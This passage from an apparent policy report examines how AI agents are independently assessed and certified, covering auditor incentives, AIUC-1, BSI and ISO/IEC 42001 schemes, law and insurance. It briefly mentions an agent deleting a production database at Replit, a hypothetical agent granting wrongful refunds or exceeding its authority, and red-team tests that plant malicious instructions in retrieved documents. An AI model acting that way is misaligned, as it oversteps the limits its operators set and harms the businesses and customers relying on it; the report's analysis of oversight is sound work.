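Developers object that deeper access could leak trade secrets or the model itself. Casper and colleagues reply that an assessor can run its analysis on the developer's servers, through an interface that prevents copying of the weights. Some results would still allow an assessor to reconstruct parts of the model, so somebody has to settle disputes over particular requests. Assessors can also work on site under contracts that penalize disclosure, much as more than 300 International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors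 work on site at nuclear facilities. Developers already accept a similar risk with their own staff, because competitors regularly recruit them.

Technical protections are less mature than legal ones. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic and AISI used secure hardware to protect both the model and the tests, but this has so far been done only on small systems outside production. Bringing auditors on site under a confidentiality agreement needs no new technology, and companies already do this when considering a merger.

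### Who pays the auditor

Good access is of little use if the assessor has a reason not to report what it finds. In most certification, the company under assessment chooses and pays the assessor, so an assessor that fails too many clients may lose them to a more lenient rival.

The best evidence of the effect comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain industrial plants had to hire an auditor every year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 plants, run with the state's pollution regulator. About half the plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent engineers to repeat a sample of their measurements. In the second year,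 the researchers also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest fall that came mostly from the worst polluters.

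Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so hiring more honest people doesn't fully explain the change. However, the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The regulator's power to punish plants probably also mattered, since without it an honest report would have given plants little reason to spend money on cleaner equipment.

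The effect could be weaker in AI assessment because tests are harder to repeat. An engineer can put a probe into the same chimney a few weeks later, but anyone repeating an agent's test needs the same model version, tools and data. If the tester doesn't have them, the vendor can blame any discrepancy on an update. To repeat measurements as Gujarat did, a certification scheme would have to keep a working copy of each system it certified.

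### When information doesn't reach the checker

The US Federal Aviation Administration doesn't have enough staff to check every detail of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the certification work on its behalf. On the 737 MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. Boeing first designed it for unusual manoeuvres at high speed, then extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail much further. A single faulty sensor could trigger it, and this happened on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

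In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what training pilots need. The group didn't learn that MCAS had been extended to low speeds, and left MCAS out of its report on training. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots of fraud. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS, a delay he judged catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this and didn't tell the agency.

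The FAA delegated to these employees because they knew far more about the aircraft than its own staff, but Boeing paid their salaries and decided their promotions. The FAA also couldn't ask about changes it didn't know existed. Congress responded in late 2020 by requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and giving the FAA a say in who may act on the agency's behalf. An AI certifier that relies on a vendor's internal testers could impose the same rules and require the vendor to report every change in what an agent can do, even if no one asks.

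The certifier of breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) was separate from the manufacturer but still missed a fraud that lasted years. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, assessed PIP's quality system under EU rules. It visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, so PIP's staff could hide the industrial silicone. It never inspected PIP's business records or had the implants tested. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after some 300,000 women had received PIP implants.

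The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to test devices, examine business records or make unannounced visits, although they had to act on signs that a device might not comply. TÜV Rheinland could therefore have followed the rules without learning what was in the implants. EU law now requires certifiers of such devices to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test samples.

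The woman who brought the case argued that invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. An AI assessor could use similar evidence. If a vendor claims to run its agent on an expensive model, the model developer's bills should show enough use to support the claim. The assessor could also test the live agent on a date the vendor doesn't know in advance, since an assessor that examines only the vendor's policies is repeating the mistake made with PIP.

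### New York's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them independently audited for bias every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, and compares the rates in an "impact ratio".

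*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 posted audit reports and 13 posted notices. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether their software falls under it. When an employer has posted nothing, an outsider can't tell whether it is ignoring the law or doesn't use software the law covers.

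Published audits can leave out most applicants. The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) describes one that calculated its figures from about 10 million applications and excluded almost 40 million more in which the candidate's race was unknown. Suppose that where race is known, a tool selects 10% of white applicants and 9% of Black applicants. The impact ratio is 0.9, above the 0.8 that US regulators commonly use as a warning line. If the tool selects 10% and 6% in the four-fifths of applications where race is unknown, and the racial mix is the same, the ratio across all applications is 0.66.

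*Auditing the Audits*, a study of the published reports, found that this was a common problem. After allowing for missing data, it found that many of the tools could have fallen below the 0.8 line. It also criticised auditors for combining data in unclear ways, misusing test data, and choosing metrics that don't reflect how employers use the tools. An employer could therefore post an independent audit on time that tells applicants very little about bias.

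City officials didn't catch much of this. DLA Piper reports that the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of the law "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit. City staff had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. As in Gujarat, it took a second review to show how poor the first one was. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

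### What the remedies cost

Accreditation is the most familiar remedy, but TÜV Rheinland had official approval throughout the PIP affair. Brundage and colleagues therefore want accreditation to come with an oversight body that inspects audits and can revoke an auditor's credentials, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does for auditors of US listed companies. Such a body would need funding, and the paperwork would be hardest on the small specialist groups that know most about AI. Brundage and colleagues would let people without accreditation do limited technical work on a larger team.

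Firms that sell assurance are also writing their own rules. AIQA's *Six Principles Define What Makes AI Governance Assurance Worthy of Public Trust* (2026), a press release from a company that sells governance ratings, sets out principles such as independence and accountability. It exaggerates in claiming that no public standard had defined what makes assurance credible. International standards for certification bodies have long covered impartiality, and in January Brundage and colleagues were already citing AEF-1, a standard that requires AI evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest.

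Assigning assessors at random has the best evidence behind it and needn't cost much more than the assessments. If 800 banks that use the same agent each paid $125 into a pool, they could buy two $50,000 assessments and pick the assessors at random. But the pool's manager would have to exclude assessors who lack the right skills or work for a competitor, and in a small field this might leave only two or three. A vendor can also refuse to join a voluntary scheme that won't let it choose its assessor, so large buyers or a regulator would probably have to require participation.

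Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of funding, including insurers, regulators and an industry levy. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay, but they recommend no particular funding model because there is so little evidence. Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, so they have good reason to want accurate audits, but only for harms their policies cover. An organisation such as AIUC, which combines a certification standard with insurance, may also want to sign up more customers.

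A registry could instead let vendors choose their assessors and then have somebody else repeat a random sample of the assessments. Hsu and colleagues leave open whether a registry should do this. If it rechecks a share s of certificates, and an assessor has issued k that it shouldn't have, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1-(1-s)^k$$

If an assessor issues ten bad certificates, rechecking 5% of certificates at random has a 40% chance of catching at least one of them, and rechecking 20% has an 89% chance. If a recheck costs $50,000, the same as the original assessment, rechecking 5% adds $2,500 to the cost of each certificate and rechecking 20% adds $10,000. The detection chances assume that the second assessor finds every fault, which is optimistic. Rechecking would still deter careless assessors if a single bad result put their accreditation at risk.

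Making assessors liable for bad work gives them a reason to be careful, but a firm that earned $50,000 for an assessment might face a claim for $10 million. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors may respond by refusing to examine the riskiest systems, which most need examining. They suggest legally protecting auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice, as long as someone remains liable for the harm. Courts have found that balance difficult. Germany's highest civil court rejected one woman's claim against TÜV Rheinland in 2017, while a Paris appeal court found the firm negligent in 2021.

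Rotation, which requires a company to change assessors every few years, limits how close the company and its assessor can become. EU law generally requires listed companies to change financial auditors after ten years. However, the vendor has to pay for each new assessor to learn the system from scratch, and a vendor that chooses the replacement can look for a lenient one.

Public reports are the cheapest remedy, but New York's experience shows the need for a list of who has to publish them. A useful report would state who paid, what access the assessor had, and how much data was missing. Brundage and colleagues would let companies publish a summary if the auditor confirms it is fair. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can.

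### Are there enough assessors?

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR has between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research has 15 to 20. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, but it is a government body that vendors can't simply hire.

Three hundred specialists may be enough to audit the leading developers. If an AAL-2 audit took ten people six months, they could carry out 60 a year, which is more than the number of companies at the frontier. Brundage and colleagues also expect that the field could cover most of those companies at the lower levels. They add that many experts hold shares in the companies they would audit, and that these are often private companies whose shares are hard to sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar experts from leading an audit of a company they hold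 shares in, but would let them contribute if they disclose their holdings.

There are far too few specialists to assess deployments. If a level 3 Profile takes three people two weeks, the same 300 specialists, working 45 weeks a year, could complete 2,250 assessments annually. Both worked examples in the draft by Hsu and colleagues expire after a month. At that rate, each deployment would need 12 assessments a year, and the whole field could keep about 187 deployments verified. BNY alone reports more than 125 live AI use cases on its platform.

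Training more people will take years. The Certification Working Group found in 2024 that experts who understood both AI and certification were "too few and too far between". Brundage and colleagues suggest recruiting academics, including graduate students, who already have many of the technical skills. But much of the work on a deployment doesn't need an AI specialist. IT auditors, who are much more numerous, already check credentials, logs and approval records. They could handle most of a bank's Profile and leave the specialists to test the models and platforms that many banks share.

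## The certification programmes now on offer

AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, already splits the work between IT auditors and AI specialists. Audit firms check the vendor's policies, settings and logs. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the start-up that wrote the standard, attacks the agent and records how it responds. AIUC launched publicly in July 2025. It also has an insurance business, which makes its position unusual and contentious. Most other programmes assess documents or management processes, and those that test a product's behaviour don't necessarily issue a certificate.

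### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which the company sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, includes that month's version of the standard. That version has 51 requirements in force, grouped under data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Some are optional, and some apply only to certain kinds of agent. For each requirement, the standard lists what a vendor should do and often further steps it may take.

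Four requirements come under reliability.

| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| D001 | Safeguards against invented output, such as fact-checking, citations and flags on uncertain answers |
| D002 | Tests for invented output by outside experts, at least every three months |
| D003 | Limits on the agent's use of tools, such as a list of approved functions, transaction caps and logs |
| D004 | Tests of tool use by outside experts, at least every three months |

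myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations* lists D002 as mandatory for agents that generate text or speech, and myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls* lists D004 as mandatory for agents that automate actions.

The four requirements define reliability much more narrowly than Princeton's twelve metrics do. None of them covers whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, whether it copes with a reworded request, or how often it does its job correctly.

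AIUC gives the example of an agent that might attempt an unauthorised refund. The vendor would show which payment tools the agent can use, what limits apply and what the logs record, and an outside tester would try to make the agent exceed its authority. This would be good evidence that an agent with a $100 limit can't pay out $10,000. But an agent that refunds $80 to a customer who doesn't qualify has still used an approved tool within its limit. Under the reliability tests, this needn't count as a failure unless the agent also invented something, such as a refund policy. The vendor could add wrongful refunds to its own list of risks, and a separate safety requirement would then call for outside tests of them, but a vendor with a serious refund problem has little reason to list them.

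The requirements also do not set a maximum failure rate, a minimum number of tests or a level of confidence. In AIUC's example, the assessment report records the criteria for passing, what went wrong and how the vendor fixed it. Two agents could therefore hold the same certificate after meeting different criteria, and a buyer would have to read both reports to find out.

D003 lists human approval of sensitive operations as an optional step. A coding agent that can delete a database without asking anyone could therefore qualify, if its other restrictions satisfied the auditor. Those restrictions might still have prevented the Replit deletion, for example by denying the agent access to live data.

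### How an agent gets the certificate

The vendor first decides which product to certify. Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, describes the rest of the process from the viewpoint of Schellman, the audit firm he works for. AIUC compares the vendor's policies and safeguards with the standard and helps it fix any gaps, including technical ones. AIUC then runs its tests, and finally the auditor reviews the evidence. Most organisations take four to eight weeks.

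The tests consist largely of attacks. Schellman (2026) describes thousands of scenarios derived from real incidents, and Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* puts the number above 5,000. Mindgard, which sells security tests for AI, points out in *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) that these scenarios include variations of the same techniques. The same malicious instruction might arrive in a user's message, in a retrieved document, or in another language, and each version counts separately. Results for these versions will tend to agree, as they do for test cases written from a template, so 5,000 scenarios may provide only as much evidence as a few hundred independent ones.

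Attacks are also a poor sample of an agent's ordinary work, because few customers attack it and many make muddled requests that no attacker would try.

The auditor looks at how the vendor runs the product. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's part as an audit of operational controls, including governance, policies and processes. Sensiba, an audit firm with provisional accreditation from AIUC, says auditors must also review production code, configuration and logs. An auditor with that access could find credentials that let the agent do more than the vendor claims. A tester who could only send the agent messages might easily miss them.

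The certificate lasts 12 months, provided the agent undergoes technical tests at least every three months. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, the vendor receives a certificate, a badge for its website, and a full report with the test results. Fin, which sells a customer-service agent, advises buyers to ask for the report because the certificate usually covers only specific products. They should also check which version of the standard the auditor used, because AIUC revises it every quarter. The January 2026 revision added a large set of controls for voice agents.

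Mindgard wrote in mid-2026 that AIUC had published no procedure for an agent that fails a quarterly test. AIUC's July submission cites a guide to recertification, which a buyer should check to see whether a failed test suspends the certificate and whether customers are told.

Quarterly tests shorten the time a bad update can go unnoticed. In the earlier refund example, the vendor switched models on 10 June. With outside tests due on 1 June and 1 September, the new model would run for 83 days before being tested externally. The shop would pay about 330 extra wrongful refunds, compared with 1,050 under a one-year certificate, provided the September test checked for them.

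AIUC-1 also calls for the vendor to approve certain changes and test them internally before release. These include a new model, a material edit to the agent's instructions, new or removed guardrails, and changes that shift the agent's evaluation results by around 10%. This should catch some bad updates sooner, but the testers work for the company that wants to release the update.

Mindgard names ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, as the first company to earn the certificate. ElevenLabs also obtained the first insurance policy backed by AIUC-1. According to Insurtech Insights, the policy covers what the company's voice agents do after customers deploy them. Those customers may give the agents very different instructions and tools, so a certificate for the vendor's product can't show that each customer has set up its agent safely. AIUC made the same general point to the Financial Stability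 Board, saying that certificates held by a provider can inform a bank's checks but don't show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled.

### One company in several roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and arranges insurance for certified agents. Most certification schemes divide several of these jobs among different organisations. For example, national bodies accredit the certifiers that audit companies against ISO standards, and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants governs SOC 2, the usual security report for software vendors.

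In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser raises three concerns. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor has a lot of freedom to decide what the certificate covers. The vendor also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Zeltser's greatest concern is the chain of incentives from AIUC's standard to its insurance. He compares it to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued debt paid the agencies that rated it. He also cites the security researcher Zack Korman, who argues that AIUC has a conflict of interest at every step.

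AIUC has another conflict of interest because it helps vendors before testing them. ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products, bars those bodies from consulting for their clients, because they would then be judging their own advice. Telling a vendor that it has no transaction cap is ordinary feedback, but if AIUC helped design the cap and then tested it, it would be much closer to assessing its own work.

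AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC directly. Co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that regulation is hard to get right and that AI developers were already retreating from their voluntary commitments. He sees insurance as a third way to align incentives, one that can change with the technology.

Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, cite a precedent from 1752, Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company in Philadelphia, which encouraged people to build in brick and helped spread better ways of preventing fires. Insurers later funded Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical products in the 1890s and went on to write standards and certify products against them. Combining some of these roles can therefore work, though in both cases the insurers paid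 the claims when buildings burned.

AIUC's exposure appears to be smaller. According to Mindgard, media reports indicate that AIUC isn't a licensed insurer. It designs and prices the policies, and a licensed partner issues them and pays the claims. AIUC earns commission, some of which may depend on how low the losses are. Under this arrangement, heavy losses would reduce AIUC's future income, and it might lose its partner, but the losses wouldn't come out of its own capital.

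The incentive also works only for certified vendors that buy the insurance. Suppose AIUC certified 200 vendors and 20 of them took out policies. A serious failure at one of the other 180 would damage AIUC's reputation but wouldn't affect its commission. AIUC could answer much of the criticism by publishing what share of certified vendors it insures and how its commission changes with losses.

A separate accreditation body would also help, as would having another laboratory repeat a sample of AIUC's tests. AIUC discloses its commercial interest in outside assurance and warns that relying on a few providers or test methods can create "correlated false confidence". That warning applies to AIUC-1 itself, because if its scenarios all omit the same kind of failure, every certified agent will have the same untested weakness.

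None of this shows that AIUC has passed an agent it should have failed. The arrangement also has advantages, since a company that sees both test results and insurance claims can learn which tests predict losses and revise the standard within months. A buyer can reasonably treat a full AIUC-1 report as evidence about an agent's controls, while taking into account who produced the test results.

### BSI's three schemes

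On 14 October 2026 the British Standards Institution (BSI), which also audits for AIUC-1, announced three assessments of its own. The three differ in what they cover and in the documents they lead to, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*.

The AI Performance Assessment is the only one of the three that centres on testing behaviour. It covers finished applications built on language models, such as chatbots and document summarisers, along with the customer's own data, instructions and guardrails. BSI can test whether answers are correct, relevant and consistent with the facts, how good summaries are, and whether the output is toxic. The customer receives an evaluation of the application's strengths and weaknesses. Biometric Update mentions no pass mark or certificate for this scheme.

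These measures are better suited to a chatbot that answers questions than to an agent that acts. A support agent could explain the refund policy correctly and then refund the wrong customer. A company that wanted BSI to test an agent would therefore have to ask for tests of the agent's actions as well.

BSI's AI Risk Management Assessment leads to a certificate, a technical report and the BSI Mark of Trust. BSI examines how well the developer identifies and controls the risks of a particular product, using NIST's risk framework and the ISO/IEC 23894 guidance. The developer of a mediocre chatbot could earn the mark by knowing the chatbot's weaknesses and managing them well. It is useful for buyers to know that a developer manages risks well, but many who see the mark will assume that BSI found the chatbot's answers accurate.

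The third scheme assesses biometric systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as software that identifies people at a distance or infers their emotions. BSI reviews the technical documents, the developer's quality system and, where applicable, the model's capabilities and data. The EU hasn't yet designated BSI as a notified body, an assessor whose certificates count under the Act, so for now the scheme is a pilot that can help developers prepare but can't satisfy the law.

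BSI's competitors offer a similar mixture. DEKRA, a German testing company, won accreditation from the Dutch Accreditation Council in March to assess the same kinds of biometric system, but it hadn't announced designation as a notified body either. SGS, TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland sell combinations of tests, document reviews and help with preparation. Biometric Update warns that these services aren't interchangeable and advises customers to ask who will recognise the result.

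### Certifying the management system

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Its auditors do not have to run the AI product.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* explains that the certificate lasts three years and that auditors return annually. These visits take about a third as long as the original review, usually two to five days or more, and consist of reading documents and meeting the responsible staff.

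If the company had replaced its model since the last visit, the auditor would ask whether it had followed its own process for doing so. A company that tested the new version, found that it granted more wrongful refunds, recorded the risk and accepted it might well conform. For a buyer, the main value of the certificate is that such a record probably exists and that somebody is responsible for it. Sigman therefore treats ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 as complementary, since the first looks at the organisation and the second at a particular agent. (Schellman sells audits for both.)

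BSI also certifies organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, with accreditation from three national bodies. A vendor might truthfully advertise that BSI has assessed its AI whether BSI assessed its management system, its risk controls, its AIUC-1 paperwork or its chatbot's answers. BSI would measure how often the product gets things right only if it assessed the chatbot's answers.

### Trials in Switzerland and Singapore

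Two other programmes have focused more on assessment methods than on selling certificates. In Switzerland, the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) and the certifier CertX developed a scheme that covers reliability, transparency, safety and security, and human oversight. They divided each area into detailed objectives and matched the objectives with methods and metrics for assessors. They tried the methods on real use cases and connected the checks to the tools developers use to manage a model, so that developers could repeat the checks as the model changed. Such trials can show that an assessor can carry out the checks, but showing that the results predict failures would require tracking the systems in use.

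In 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and Infocomm Media Development Authority ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testers. Each pair decided what mattered for its own application and tested for it. The organisations received test results, but the pilot set no common pass mark.

The pairs found it hard to decide what to measure and to obtain realistic test data. They also learned that checking only the final answer could miss faults in earlier steps, and that people had to check the AI models used as judges. The two agencies used these lessons in a starter kit for testing applications, which covers risks such as invented facts, undesirable content, data leaks and hostile prompts. Because every pair ran different tests, a buyer couldn't use the results to rank vendors.

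### What each programme measures

The table compares the programmes on four things a reliability claim needs, going by their published requirements and descriptions.

| Programme | Varied context | Emergent behaviour | Failure rates with uncertainty | Behaviour after a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Partly, through attacks and off-topic requests | No requirement for long or multi-agent tests | Test results, but no required margin of error | Outside tests at least every three months |
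| BSI performance assessment | Partly, through the customer's own data and instructions | Not among the announced measures | Scores, with no announced margin of error | No announced retest |
| BSI risk-management assessment | Only how the developer manages such risks | Only how the developer manages such risks | No | No announced retest |
| BSI biometric pilot | Mainly through the developer's documents | Not among the announced checks | No announced margin of error | No announced retest |
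| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | No | No | Annual audits of the process |
| ZHAW and CertX | Depends on the metrics chosen | Not a stated aim | Depends on the metrics chosen | Developers can repeat the checks |
| Singapore's pilot | Yes, with tests chosen for each application | Depended on the tester | No common requirement | No, the tests were a single exercise |

The column on failure rates would be the easiest to improve. AIUC already runs thousands of scenarios, so it could publish the numbers of attempts, failures and distinct templates for each type of failure. A buyer could then calculate a margin of error without further tests.

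Covering emergent behaviour would take far more resources. AIUC recommended in its submission that tests of agents in banks include interactions between agents, but its own standard doesn't list such a test among its requirements. A certifier adding one would need the customer's other agents, or realistic copies of them, and enough time for problems to develop.

### Why vendors want certificates

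Most vendors can legally sell an agent without any of these certificates, so demand comes mainly from customers. Zeltser considers requests from buyers the clearest reason to get AIUC-1. A vendor that sells to 100 large companies may face 100 security questionnaires about its agent, and a report that covers most of them could save months of work. BSI cites a survey in which 67% of business leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an outside organisation had validated them. This is weak evidence that certified tools deserve more trust, because BSI sells such validation and the survey measures what people say they want.

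Buyers can use their contracts to influence what vendors pay to have tested. A vendor that needs only "AIUC-1 or equivalent" will look for the quickest way to get certified, but one that must report the number of wrongful refunds in 3,000 realistic requests will have to find somebody who can measure that.

Insurance could become a stronger source of demand for certification. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* shows how powerful insurance can be in shipping. Nearly all major oil ports require tankers to carry liability insurance, so when tankers carrying Iranian oil lost access to it, they couldn't unload and Iran's exports fell sharply. Similarly, if banks bought agents only from insured vendors and insurers asked for a certificate, vendors would need one even though no law required it.

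Some insurers are limiting their exposure to AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. On the podcast Security & GRC Decoded, two AIUC staff members discuss why insurers have begun to exclude AI risks and why past losses are no longer a good guide to future ones. AIUC benefits from these exclusions because vendors that lose ordinary cover may need a special policy. Kvist predicted a $500 billion market for insuring AI agents.

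However, an insurance policy doesn't prove that an agent is reliable, because an insurer can make money from covering a poor one by charging a high premium, excluding the most likely losses or capping payouts. If insurers charged certified vendors much less than similar uncertified ones, that would be more informative, because the insurers would be risking their own money on the difference.

### What the law requires

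The EU's AI Act is the most important law in this area, but it lets developers assess their own systems, without outside certification, for most of the uses it lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. The main exception is biometrics, where a developer needs an assessment by an outside certifier, called a notified body, unless it has fully applied the EU's agreed technical standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the approval procedures for those products.

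The EU's AI Omnibus also postponed these duties. The deadline for the listed uses moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for high-risk AI in regulated products is now August 2028. This gives assessors more time to seek designation as notified bodies, but in the meantime a vendor that advertises "EU AI Act certification" for a high-risk system is probably referring to a voluntary assessment.

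The Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. For systems that keep learning in use, changes that the developer planned and documented at the start don't count as substantial modifications. This exemption resembles the FDA's change control plans and has the same weakness when a vendor doesn't know how its supplier's next model will behave. A certificate that a notified body issues for a listed use can last up to four years.

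Much of the US debate has been about who should appoint the assessors. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes proposals in which a state sets safety outcomes and licenses private organisations that compete to certify developers. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 followed this model. It would have had the attorney general designate the certifiers, and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries and damage. Another California bill from 2025, AB 1405, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency.

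Legal protection would make certificates much more valuable to developers, and lenient certifiers more attractive. A developer that could save $50 million in court with a certificate might pay ten times the usual fee to an assessor that was sure to issue one. AI Frontiers objects to letting developers choose their own certifiers for this kind of reason, and proposes compulsory liability insurance so that insurers lose money if they misjudge the risk. But insurers with little relevant loss data may charge too much, or refuse to cover the developers whose systems most need checking. Enrolling auditors, as AB 1405 proposed, would create a list of them, but developers would still pay the auditors who assess them.

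At the federal level, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House on 29 September 2026 that covers internal controls and outside auditors. According to NDTV Profit, it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. The accord may increase demand for audits of the six companies, but it does little to help a bank find out whether a vendor's alert-triage agent works, even if the agent runs on one of those companies' models.

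### Do certified agents cause fewer losses?

In its submission, AIUC argues for outside assurance but gives no figures on whether certified agents cause fewer incidents or insurance claims, which is what a buyer would most like to know. Trout and colleagues argue from incentives and the history of fire insurance. AIUC-1 had no authorised outside auditor until February 2026, so agents certified under the present arrangement have had little time to build a record.

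Ordinary cybersecurity has evidence closer to what a buyer would want. The British government reports that organisations with the controls in Cyber Essentials, its basic security certificate, make 92% fewer insurance claims. However, organisations that volunteer for certification are probably more careful to begin with, so the certificate may explain only part of the difference. Cyber Essentials also checks for well-understood protections such as software updates and firewalls, whereas nobody yet knows which controls best prevent losses from AI agents.

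A similar comparison for agents would need a lot of data. If 4% of uncertified vendors had a serious claim each year and certification halved this to 2%, researchers would need to follow about 1,100 vendors of each kind for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to allow for how much work each agent did, because an agent that handles a million requests has more chances to fail than one that handles a thousand.

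Comparing each vendor's record before and after certification would reduce the bias from careful companies volunteering first, but vendors' agents and workloads would also change over that period. A large insurer could run a better test by offering to pay for certification for a random half of its willing clients, then comparing claims between the two halves. This would measure the effect of the offer even if some clients never finished the process.

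Any of these studies would need consistent records of failures. AIUC has proposed a common set of categories for incidents and near misses, including what failed, what harm resulted, how long detection took and which control limited the loss. If insurers adopted these categories and shared anonymised claims, researchers could learn which parts of a certificate predict fewer losses, and vendors could stop paying for the other parts.
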